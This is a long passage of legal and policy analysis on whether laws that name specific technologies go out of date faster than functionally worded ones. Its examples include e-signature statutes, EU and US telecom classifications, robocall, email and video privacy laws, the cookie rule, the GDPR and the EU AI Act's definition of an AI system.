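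By then the states had passed quite different laws. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* describes some observers who feared 50 inconsistent regimes and others who hoped users would choose the most sensible one. Congress settled the matter in E-SIGN, which limits what states may do. A state may displace E-SIGN's main rule by adopting the uniform act, as 49 have now done. It may also write its own procedures, but these may not require a specific technology or give it "greater legal status or effect", except in the state's own purchasing. In *Utah's PKI experiment*, the technologist Udell (2002) recalls his dismay that the federal bill gave no guidance on keys or certification authorities. He then accepted that government should not prescribe such things, but later wavered again.

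The core definition has not changed since 2000, and businesses rely on it for many kinds of signatures. Its main drawback is that somebody has to prove in court who clicked. In 2014 a California appeal court refused to hold a car dealership's employee to an arbitration agreement with an electronic signature on it, because the manager who vouched for the signature hadn't explained how she knew it was his. A certificate from a licensed authority would have established in advance whose signature it was.

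The most outdated part of E-SIGN is its detailed requirement that, before a company sends legally required notices electronically, consumers must consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open the files. This made sense when people might lack the right software, but now it mostly adds a step. Senators have introduced bills since 2020 to remove it.

Technology-neutral signature laws clearly did better, but they are a limited guide to AI safety rules for two reasons. Utah was trying to create a system of trust between strangers, while E-SIGN only removed a legal obstacle, which is much easier to do in wording that lasts. Signature laws also give people a benefit, so someone whose method falls outside the definition has a reason to complain or switch methods, unlike a company that escapes a safety rule.

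### One tier with a stronger effect

The EU combined the two approaches. Its 1999 directive barred courts from rejecting a signature merely because it was electronic, and it gave signatures that met stricter technical conditions the same legal standing as handwritten ones. The eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014 to replace the directive, has applied since July 2016. It recognises three levels of signature. A simple signature can be a typed name. An advanced signature must identify the signer, be under the signer's sole control and reveal later changes to the document. A qualified signature must also use a certified device and a certificate from a state-supervised provider. Only a qualified signature automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten one, and every member state must recognise it.

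German law requires a fixed-term employment contract to record its end date in writing. In 2021 a Berlin labour court held an end date invalid because both sides had signed the contract through an online tool that did not produce qualified signatures. The employee was left with a permanent job. For most other contracts, a simple signature would have been enough.

The 1999 directive's description of an advanced signature named no method, but it contained an assumption about hardware. It required signers to keep the means of signing under their sole control, which suited a smart card in a wallet. By 2014 providers wanted to hold people's keys on secure servers and let them sign from a phone. The new regulation therefore requires only that signers can, with a high level of confidence, use their signing data under their sole control. Legislators made this modest change while replacing the directive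 anyway.

The weak point has been low use of the qualified level, as in Germany. The EU's 2024 revision takes roughly Windley's approach. By the end of 2026, member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet that lets individuals make qualified signatures for free for non-professional purposes. If people don't use it, they can still sign, because ordinary electronic signatures remain valid. Utah had much less to fall back on before 2000. A bad choice of method does less harm when the law adds that method as one privileged option than when everything depends on it.

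### Networks, copper and radio

Telecom law shows what happens when companies do gain by falling outside a definition. Until 2002 each kind of network in Europe had its own rules. The European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002) replaced these with a single framework and directed national regulators to aim for technological neutrality. It defined an electronic communications network by its function, as a system that transmits signals by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry.

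Meyers and colleagues regard this as a success, since the definition has covered many technologies that arrived later. Legislators adjusted it twice, clarifying its boundaries without changing its core. In 2009 the European Union added network elements "which are not active", meaning passive parts such as ducts and masts. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), usually called the Electronic Communications Code, later covered networks without a permanent infrastructure, such as those that devices form directly with each other.

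Neutral wording can still change what a law does. The European Commission once defined a market for "metallic" local loops, the lines that connect homes to a telephone exchange, and regulators could make a dominant company open these lines to competitors. The Commission later deleted "metallic", which made the definition look neutral between copper and fibre. Kamecke and Körber (2008), in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*, argue that the word had never expressed a preference for copper. They say it identified a bottleneck, the old network that former monopolies had inherited, and that deleting it let regulators reach fibre lines without that history. They call neutrality a possible "Trojan Horse" for more regulation. Copper was a fairly good proxy for inherited market power, so removing it made the rule broader but not more accurate.

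Radio licences were tied to a named technology for longer. A 1987 directive reserved frequencies around 900 MHz for the GSM standard, and the EU opened them to newer systems in 2009. The GSM rule did its job for 22 years before it needed replacing. Maxwell and Bourreau explain that after the change operators could, in theory, run 4G on spectrum licensed for GSM, though they had to ask the regulator, which checked the effect on competition. They add that even a neutral licence favours some technologies, because the engineers who divide up the spectrum have particular ones in mind.

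### SkypeOut and Gmail

The 2002 directive's definition of a *service* caused much more trouble than its definition of a network. It defined an electronic communications service as one that people normally pay for and that consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". The wording names no technology, but it defines the service by the engineering task of moving signals rather than by letting people talk or write to each other. This made no difference while telephone companies did both. Software companies then began offering calls and messages over other people's networks, which let people communicate without the software companies moving the signals themselves.

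Belgium's telecom regulator wrote to Skype in 2011 about SkypeOut, a paid feature that let people call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer. Anyone offering an electronic communications service in Belgium had to notify the regulator. Skype replied that it relied on other operators to transmit the signals and transmitted none itself. In 2016 the regulator fined it €223,454, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

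In *Skype v IBPT* (5 June 2019), the CJEU ruled that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service. Skype charged its users and had agreements with the telephone companies that completed the calls. Ownership of the wires didn't matter, because Skype was responsible to its customers for transmitting their voices. Skype couldn't avoid the law by disclaiming that responsibility in its terms and conditions, since any provider could then do the same.

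Eight days later the same five judges decided the Gmail case. In 2012 Germany's regulator had ordered Google to register Gmail, and a Cologne court had agreed, reasoning that the question should not be purely technical and that the service was mainly for communicating with other people. In the CJEU's *Google LLC contro Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019), the judges disagreed. They accepted that Google conveys signals, because its servers split messages into packets and send them onto the internet. But internet access providers and network operators do most of the conveying and are responsible for it, so Gmail did not consist "wholly or mainly" in conveyance. Google's own network in Germany didn't change this. The judges left the German court to check whether anything else made Google responsible to its users for the transmission. According to Clifford Chance (2020), the German court closed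 the case in February 2020, more than seven years after the order.

Summaries of these cases are often wrong. Meyers and colleagues, for example, cite the *Skype* judgment for the claim that internet calling services such as Skype fell outside the definition. The claim is wrong for SkypeOut, which Skype later registered, as the Dutch regulator ACM confirms in *SkypeOut registered as public electronic communication service*. It holds only for free calls between two Skype users, which were not at issue and which the judges mentioned in passing. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* explains the difference between Gmail and SkypeOut in commercial terms, with Google starting the conveyance and Skype reselling it as its own.

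The legal status of a service therefore depended on contracts that its users never saw. The outcome for email was especially odd because the directive's preamble listed "electronic mail conveyance services" among the things it covered. The preamble dates from a time when internet providers typically ran their customers' email too.

EU legislators had replaced the definition before the judgments. The Code, adopted in December 2018, keeps the conveyance of signals as one kind of service and adds another, the "interpersonal communications service", which lets a limited number of people exchange information with each other and choose who receives it. Its preamble explains that users don't care whether a provider conveys the signals itself. The new category covers ordinary email and free Skype calls, but not blogs, video on demand, or a chat function that is only a minor extra to another service,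 as it might be in some online games.

The Code still uses a technical feature to determine how much a provider must do, though not whether the law covers the provider. Services that connect to public telephone numbers have more duties than those that don't. The Code's stated reason is that the connected services benefit from a publicly guaranteed system in which every number can reach every other.

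This episode is the clearest evidence that functional wording alone is not enough. Drafters also have to choose between describing a service by how it is engineered and by what it does for users. The engineering version looked neutral in 2002 but was out of date within about ten years. The user version has had much less time to go out of date, since member states only had to apply it from December 2020.

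### How American broadband kept changing category

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 also classifies services by what they do. A *telecommunications service* transmits information of the user's choosing, for a fee, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. The definition applies whatever facilities the company uses. An *information service* offers a "capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information. A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can forbid it to block or slow particular websites. Information services are largely free of such rules.

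Internet access fits both descriptions. Customers pay for packets to travel to and from the sites they choose, which sounds like transmission. But they can also retrieve web pages, and providers include systems that look up site addresses and store copies of popular content. Supporters of common-carrier rules see those extras as merely managing the network, while opponents see them as part of what the customer buys.

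| Year | Decision | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC, on internet access over telephone lines | Transmission part is telecommunications |
| 2002 | FCC, on cable internet | Information |
| 2005 | Supreme Court upholds the cable decision, and the FCC extends it to telephone lines | Information |
| 2015 | FCC, upheld on appeal in 2016 | Telecommunications |
| 2017 | FCC, largely upheld on appeal in 2019 | Information |
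| 2024 | FCC, suspended by an appeal court within months | Telecommunications |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit appeal court | Information |

The statutory definitions stayed the same throughout. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Act was ambiguous and that courts should accept a reasonable reading by the agency. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a pizzeria that bakes and delivers can't claim it doesn't offer delivery. In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the general rule of deferring to agencies. The Sixth Circuit then decided for itself which reading was best, and held on 2 January 2025 that broadband providers offer at least a capability to retrieve information. That August, the main advocacy groups on the losing side said they would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

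Technical change explains little of this. The internet worked much the same in 2017 as in 2015, but the presidency and the FCC's majority had changed parties. Each Republican majority since 2002 chose the information category, and the Democratic majorities of 2015 and 2024 chose the other. The two categories also come from a distinction the FCC drew in 1980 between basic transmission and enhanced computer services, which assumed that companies could sell the two separately. So the Act became unclear with age, even though it covered cable, telephone lines and mobile networks without amendment.

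California's 2018 net neutrality statute avoided the problem by naming the service it covers, "broadband internet access service." A federal appeals court left the law in place in 2022, partly because the FCC had given up its own authority by classifying broadband as an information service. California's wording might eventually become outdated, but nobody has had to litigate whether the statute covers broadband.

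### Several triggers in one robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allows a closer comparison, because Congress used different kinds of trigger in one sentence to address the same nuisance. Without the recipient's consent, a caller may not ring a mobile phone using an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". A recipient can sue for $500 per call, so a caller who makes 10,000 unlawful calls risks $5 million in damages, before any increase for deliberate violations.

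The act defines an automatic dialling system as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. This described the machines of 1991, which called numbers at random or in order and could reach hospitals' emergency lines or tie up every line in an office at once. Marketers later switched to stored lists of real people, which are far more useful to them, but the calls are just as annoying to the people who get them.

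In *Facebook v. Duguid*, Noah Duguid complained that Facebook kept texting him security alerts about an account he had never had. Facebook's system sent texts to stored numbers that it associated with accounts. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the act's phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to *store* as well as to *produce*. In April 2021 all nine justices sided with Facebook, eight of them in an opinion by Justice Sotomayor which held that it applies to both. Equipment that dials from a list without using such a generator is therefore outside the act's definition. The lower court had read the act to cover any system that stores numbers and dials them automatically. Sotomayor pointed out that this reading would cover virtually every modern mobile phone, so an ordinary person could owe $500 for an automatic reply.

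Depending on how it was read, the old definition either missed most modern telemarketing or covered almost everyone with a phone. The narrower reading was probably the correct reading of the text, and it left any update of the act to Congress, which has not made one.

The word "artificial" has held up better. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that it covers AI-generated voices, including clones of real people. Weeks earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a call in a fake version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. That message was a recording, so "prerecorded" would have covered it anyway. The ruling matters more for AI agents that hold live conversations, where nothing is recorded in advance. No one in 1991 had such systems in mind, but the word describes what the person answering the phone hears, however the caller produced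 it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the dialler definition, because an agency that wanted to reach AI calls interpreted "artificial", while judges parsing a sentence interpreted the dialler clause. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the act need not follow the FCC's interpretations. Judges may therefore decide for themselves whether AI voices are "artificial", although the word's ordinary meaning makes it hard to see how they would exclude them.

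*McLaughlin* arose from a dispute over another device named in the 1991 act, the "telephone facsimile machine". The act restricts unsolicited advertisements sent to these machines, and the FCC had decided that the term did not cover online services that deliver faxes as email. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the FCC was right. The same year, trial courts split over whether a text message counts as a "call" under the act's do-not-call provisions.

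The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million under a different law, which forbids falsifying caller ID "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Kramer had made the calls appear to come from the number of a former state party official. The law depends on what the caller meant to do, so the FCC could apply it without deciding how Kramer had made the voice or dialled the numbers. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of separate state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

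## Did privacy laws last longer when they described functions?

Privacy laws regulate how people store, copy and share information, and the cost of all three has fallen sharply since the 1980s. Two American laws and two European ones dealt with that change using very different wording.

| Law | What the text named | What changed | Repair so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act (US, 1986) | Email stored for 180 days or less | Storage became cheap and people kept everything | One appeal court ruling in 2010, but the line is still in the statute |
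| Video Privacy Protection Act (US, 1988) | Video tapes "or similar audio visual materials" | Streaming, and tracking code on websites | Courts applied it to streaming from 2012 |
| Cookie rule (EU, 2002) | Storing or reading information on a user's device | Tracking that stores nothing | Guidance in 2024, new text proposed in 2025 |
| GDPR (EU, 2016) | Personal data, whatever the technique | AI models trained on scraped data | Regulators' opinion in 2024, amendments proposed in 2025 |

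### Email and the 180-day line

The 1986 act was itself a repair of the wiretap law of 1968, which protected only communications that a human ear could understand and so left out most traffic between computers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the report that accompanied the bill, quotes Senator Patrick Leahy calling the older law "hopelessly out of date". It also describes email at the time, when a subscriber's computer telephoned the mail company's computer to collect waiting messages. If the recipient had no account, the company could print the message and send it by post. Providers often kept copies for about three months in case something went wrong.

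Congress wrote a similar assumption into the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government needs a warrant to get the contents of a message that has been in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older messages, it needs only a subpoena or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant, as long as the customer eventually gets notice. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) explains that few people could keep much mail in 1986, so the law treated a message's age as a sign that its owner had abandoned it.

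The proxy failed when storage became cheap. A gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984 and about five cents in 2011. By 2012 a typical Gmail user had more than 17,000 messages on Google's servers, and the statute gave the least protection to the oldest ones.

The act also sorts providers into two kinds that were common in 1986. An *electronic communication service* carries messages, while a *remote computing service* stores or processes data for customers, as when a hospital sent its records to an outside computer. Data held by the second kind gets the weaker protection, however recent it is. Courts then had to decide how much protection a message gets once its owner has opened it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes two answers. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a copy left on the server after the user downloaded the message could count as a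 backup and so keep the stronger protection. A trial court held that opened Hotmail messages were not backups, because they existed only on Microsoft's servers. Together, these rulings gave people who read their mail in a browser less protection than people who downloaded it.

The most important challenge to the act came from Steven Warshak, whose company sold a supplement called Enzyte. In October 2004, investigators asked his internet provider, NuVox, to start saving copies of his email without telling him. They obtained about 27,000 messages with a subpoena and then a court order, and Warshak did not find out until May 2006. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and that the act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed this. But the court let the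 evidence stand because the agents had relied on the act in good faith.

The 180-day threshold can't have exposed the first batch of messages, because NuVox had been saving them for only about three months when the subpoena arrived, and its customers' mail normally disappeared from the server once they had downloaded it, much as in 1986. The government must have relied on the weaker protection for remote computing services. So the law's list of service types weakened Warshak's protection at least as much as the 180-day threshold did, and raising the threshold would not have helped him.

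The Justice Department began using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the ruling and made this its policy in 2013. That March, it stopped defending the warrantless provision before Congress (Flaherty, 2013). The House passed a bill to repeal the 180-day line by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016, but according to ZwillGen (2017) it stalled in the Senate over proposed amendments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain warrants, had argued that such bills would hamper its investigations. The latest version, the *Email Privacy Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would delete both the 180-day wording and the subsection on remote computing. Senator Mike Lee announced his support for a Senate version in June (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

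Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) notes that Congress expected the act to last a decade or perhaps two, and that members have introduced reform bills in every Congress for the past 15 years. It also explains why courts are a slow substitute for legislation. Four leading Supreme Court cases on searches and technology took between almost five and more than nine years from the search to the decision. In another case, about a 2019 warrant to identify the phones present in one area, the provider had redesigned the service before the justices heard the case.

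Ohm hoped that outdated surveillance laws would force officials back to Congress. That did not happen here because technical change gave the government more access than Congress had intended. Once prosecutors were getting warrants anyway, closing the remaining gap probably also seemed less urgent.

Other parts of the same act aged well. It defines an electronic communication as a transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or data, and courts have applied the act to text messages, private Facebook posts and private YouTube videos. But its two functional categories of service leave gaps. A search engine doesn't carry messages between people, and nobody types a query in order to store it, so the act may not protect search histories at all. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose one warrant rule for all content and a modern definition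 of "processing services". They think the old exceptions suit AI services even less than they suit cloud storage. Salgado used to run law enforcement and information security at Google, which would have to comply with the new rule.

### Video tapes "or similar audio visual materials"

A single incident led to the Video Privacy Protection Act. A video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*), and Congress passed the act the following year. The act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing, without consent, what an identifiable customer watched.

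The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". When viewers sued the streaming service Hulu under the act, Hulu argued that it applied only to physical objects. In 2012 a federal judge in California disagreed, reasoning that the words covered the content and not just the format. The drafters could not have described streaming in 1988, but by giving an example and adding "similar" materials, they let judges extend the law to it.

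Congress amended the act at the end of 2012 but left that definition alone. The old text required written consent at the time of each disclosure, which made it impractical for Netflix customers to share everything they watched on Facebook. The amendment let customers consent online once for up to two years. The consent requirement had become outdated, but the definition applied to new technology without being amended.

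The act's next problem was tracking code. Many websites include Meta code that sends Facebook the page a visitor opened and an identifier for that visitor's Facebook account. If the page shows a video, this record can closely resemble the clerk's list. The act allows damages of $2,500 per violation, so a site with a million subscribers could owe $2.5 billion. Knisely's *US Supreme Court to decide who qualifies as a consumer* identifies these damages as the reason for the volume of class actions.

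Michael Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from 247Sports.com, Paramount's sports news site, and watched videos on the site. He says Paramount disclosed his viewing to Facebook. The Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) protects any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider", as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA* quotes it. According to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to take on definition of consumer under VPPA*, the D.C. and Sixth Circuits read this as covering only people who subscribe to audiovisual material, so a newsletter subscription does not count. Two other appeal courts have held that a subscription to any of the provider's goods or services is enough.

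The Supreme Court, which had never interpreted the act, heard the case on 14 October 2026. Justice Kagan called the language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could either get consent or stop selling people's information. Justice Alito asked why so many lower court judges had rejected Salazar's literal reading. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant to read the act broadly, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected a win for privacy. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

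The dispute is over the word "consumer", which doesn't refer to tape. In 1988 a video shop's customers almost always came for videos, so nobody needed to ask which products made someone a consumer. Appeal courts also disagree about what identifies a person. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that data is identifying only if an ordinary person could use it to tell who watched what. A clerk's list of customers and their rentals easily passes that test, but a string of code sent to Facebook usually doesn't, even though Facebook can instantly match it to a name.

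The act has lasted, but it is also narrow. A website that sends Facebook a list of the articles someone read about depression or divorce does not violate it, because articles are not audiovisual. The words "or similar" let judges apply the act to films in newer media, but not to reading, even though the privacy harm is the same.

### The cookie rule

The European Union's cookie rule, Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, applies when someone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. Its operative text does not mention cookies, but it covers them because a cookie is a small file that a website asks the browser to keep and send back on later visits. Websites at first had to explain this and let users refuse. A 2009 amendment required them to get consent beforehand, except where the storage is necessary to transmit a communication or strictly necessary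 for a service the user requested, such as a shopping basket.

Hildebrandt and Tielemans saw the cookie rule as a good case for technology-specific law, but it is triggered by a technical operation that only loosely matches what people object to. In many member states, a site needs consent to use a cookie merely to count its visitors. A newspaper that profiles its subscribers from its own server records needs a cookie only to keep them logged in, and that cookie is exempt, so the GDPR is the main law that applies to the profiling.

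Websites responded with banners. In 2019 the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not consent. The next year, researchers from Aarhus, MIT and University College London studied the 10,000 most popular British websites and found that only about 12% of those using the leading suppliers of consent pop-ups met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. The rule had produced an enormous number of clicks, many of which depended mostly on the banner's design.

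The trigger does have one major advantage, which is that it is easier to enforce than most purpose-based rules because an inspector can check it. Anyone can load a page and see which cookies appear before they click. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the end of 2021 because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million in 2025, partly for setting cookies before visitors had made a choice.

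Trackers meanwhile found methods that store little or nothing. *Fingerprinting* recognises a device from its combination of screen size, fonts and settings. A *tracking pixel* is an invisible image in an email or web page that signals to a server when someone opens it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, analysed the rule phrase by phrase in guidance published in draft in 2023 and completed in October 2024. It concluded that the rule covers most of these methods. By its reading, a tracker "gains access" to information when it causes the device to send that information. Industry groups objected that this could cover a great deal of ordinary web traffic, since a browser has to send some information to load any page. They had a point, but the rule's definition was based on the device, and the alternative was to let trackers avoid the rule by changing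 technique.

Replacing the rule has proved much harder than reinterpreting it. The European Commission proposed a new regulation in 2017 and gave up on it in 2025. That November it proposed moving most of the rule into the GDPR, with new exemptions for security and for measuring a site's own audience. Websites would also have to offer one-click refusal and respect browser settings. The new exemptions depend on why a site reads the device, so after more than twenty years the Commission is trying to repair a technique-based rule by making it more purpose-based.

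### The GDPR and AI training

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since May 2018, was meant to avoid these problems. Recital 15 calls for protection that is "technologically neutral" and does not depend on the techniques used. The regulation covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. This definition has changed little since the 1995 directive, and judges have applied it to things as different as internet addresses and an examiner's comments on an exam script.

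The GDPR also covered generative AI without amendment. Italy's regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and OpenAI restored the service there about a month later after adding privacy notices and controls. No American regulator could have done this under the 1986 or 1988 acts.

But it was unclear how AI developers covered by the GDPR should comply with it. It gives people a right to have their data erased, which is simple when the data is in a database row. If a language model has learned someone's address from a scraped web page, the address is not in any one place among its billions of parameters. Regulators have disagreed about whether such a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal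 data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and confirm that AI developers can often rely on their "legitimate interests" to train models.

The technology-neutral law never became too narrow, but it became unclear, which is another way for a law to become outdated. That uncertainty affects developers, who may have to wait years for a court ruling, and people who can't find out whether they have a right they can use.

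### Purpose limitation, a duty about purposes

The GDPR targets purposes through one of its oldest principles, *purpose limitation*, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The idea dates to the 1970s and appeared in a European treaty in 1981, when few people had a computer at home. Because the organisation has to state the purpose in advance, a regulator can compare the statement with what happened without having to work out what anyone intended.

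If the organisation wants to reuse data for a new purpose without consent or specific legal authority, it has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and any safeguards. Suppose the retail chain with the biased résumé scorer operated in Europe. Applicants sent their details to get a particular job, and the chain later used those details to train a program that judges other people. The purposes are fairly close, since both involve recruitment, but a rejected applicant would hardly have expected this use and gains nothing from it. A regulator might decide either way, but it would certainly ask why the chain had kept applications for ten years.

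Fine-tuning a model on the old applications raises the same question as storing them for retrieval, because both use the applicants' data for a purpose the applicants didn't have in mind. With the distilled version, the question arises one step earlier, when the chain's engineers train the larger model.

Enforcement works best when data is used for a purpose obviously far from the one it was collected for. Belgium's regulator issued its first GDPR fine, €2,000, in 2019 to a mayor who had used email addresses from a planning matter to send election messages. Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for building a face-search service from photos that people had put online for other reasons, and the breaches it found included purpose limitation. Clearview, an American company, has resisted European regulators' fines, so even a clear breach does not guarantee effective enforcement.

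The duty to state a purpose can matter more than the test of whether later uses are compatible with it. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the national tax authority €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and €750,000 of that was for not specifying beforehand what the list was for. People on the list could be refused a payment plan for their debts, sometimes without any evidence of fraud.

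A purpose-based rule is harder to apply when the new use of data is close to the original one. After a server fault in 2018, the Hungarian telecom company Digi copied customer data into a test database and forgot to delete it. An ethical hacker accessed the copy the following year. The CJEU held in 2022 that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving customers, but that keeping the copy after the tests broke the separate rule against storing data for longer than necessary. The storage rule, which is easily measured, decided a question that the purpose rule had left open.

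Companies can also weaken the principle by stating very broad purposes. European regulators warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, yet privacy notices still contain them. General-purpose AI makes vagueness harder to avoid, because a developer may not know what a model will do. The CNIL lets such developers describe the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities instead of listing every use. This is workable, but it makes the statement of purpose closer to a technical description.

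Meta's plan to train AI on public posts by European adults shows how much room a purpose-based rule can leave for new uses of data. Many of those people had posted to keep in touch with friends, years before companies offered chatbots. Meta paused the plan in 2024 at the request of its Irish regulator, and resumed it in May 2025 after giving people a way to object. A Cologne appeal court refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction after a preliminary review, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. A principle that restrains a mayor with a mailing list may be much less effective at restraining a company that announces its new purpose, offers an opt-out and has good lawyers.

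### Nobody has counted

Among the four laws, wording that describes what people want protected, such as the contents of a message or information about a person, has broadly lasted longer than wording that describes how it is stored. But these are four famous cases from only two legislative systems, and in one of those systems it is very hard to amend any law.

No one appears to have published a systematic count of technology laws that went out of date, sorted by whether they named a technique or described a function. Political scientists have tracked which major American statutes Congress later amended or repealed, but they mostly study political causes, such as which party held power, and do not classify the laws by how they treat technology.

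Without a count of how many laws of each kind became outdated, the examples are probably biased. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws that name a technology and 100 that describe a function, and 20 of each become outdated. Critics might write about 15 of the first group, because a phrase like "video tape service provider" looks absurd, and only 5 of the second, because the wording doesn't look dated. Anyone reading the critics would conclude that naming a technology triples the risk, when in this example it makes no difference. Laws that name a technique and keep working, like the old elevator statutes that required safety clutches, also attract few articles.

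Counting amendments would not solve this. Congress amended the video act, whose definition had adapted well, but has never removed the 180-day line, which failed, so the better-drafted provision would look worse. A useful study would have to list every technology law passed in some period, classify their triggers before looking at what happened next, and check which cases each law missed or wrongly covered. That would take a lot of legal reading, and the hardest part would be finding the cases that never reached a court because the law didn't cover them.

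## What happens when an AI rule names a method?

AI law is recent enough that we can trace the main attempts to name a method from first draft to latest amendment. The European Commission made the most ambitious attempt in April 2021.

### The EU's list of techniques

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that a developer had built with at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by a person. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* reprints the list, which had three groups:

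- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating a probability as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods

The proposal also let the Commission update the list without going back to the legislature, so its drafters knew it might become outdated. The list was dropped for reasons other than the usual complaint that it would miss new techniques.

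Most critics said that the list covered too much. Four writers, among them a practising attorney and two legal academics, argued in the Oxford post that it took in calculators and decision trees. They proposed that lawmakers stop pretending the law was about AI, apply it to all digital technology, and rely on the risk categories to leave harmless products alone. Industry groups and many national governments instead wanted a narrow definition built around machine learning. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the annex and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, explaining that the law needed clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. Parliament also dropped the annex in June 2023, and preferred wording close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

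The final Act's definition largely follows the OECD's. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. The article names no technique, but recital 12 in the preamble lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible.

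The Act also required the Commission to write guidelines on the definition, which brought back the list of techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that autonomy has nothing to do with the choice of a specific technique. They then discuss supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning one at a time, and list the logic-based approaches in nearly the same words and order as the old annex. The logic-based list now includes "search and optimisation methods", which were in the annex's third group. Statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation are no longer listed.

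The guidelines exclude some techniques too, which makes them hard to apply. Suppose the retail chain from the first section, with its regression fitted to ten years of biased hiring decisions, operated in Europe. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, but the scorer is covered only if it is an AI system. The chain's lawyers would point to a paragraph in the guidelines that excludes systems used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". They could add that, according to the Commission, long use of a system may indicate that it does only basic data processing. The regulator would reply that the scorer learns from labelled examples as a spam filter does, which the Commission gives as a standard case of supervised learning. It would also point out that the Commission uses a recruitment system proposing a candidate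 to hire as an example of a recommendation. The regulator probably has the better argument, but a rejected applicant's protection shouldn't depend on how long statisticians have been using regression.

Expert systems have a similar problem. The Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, and sixteen paragraphs later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how the two differ.

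The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a small software company will probably treat them as if they were. The techniques have thus moved from an annex, which the Commission could have changed only under scrutiny from Parliament and the Council, to a document that it can rewrite alone.

The 2021 list of techniques in Annex I would have covered ChatGPT without amendment. Large language models learn mostly by self-supervised learning, which the list didn't mention, but it covered machine learning "including" the named types. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations because the proposal's list of uses didn't account for ChatGPT. Annex I was too broad from the day the Commission published it, which was a drafting fault rather than a sign of age.

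### Fine-tuning and the one-third line

In European law, fine-tuning mainly raises the question of who is responsible. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training content, among other duties. If another company fine-tunes the model and releases the result, it might count as the provider of a new model. The European Commission answered this question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

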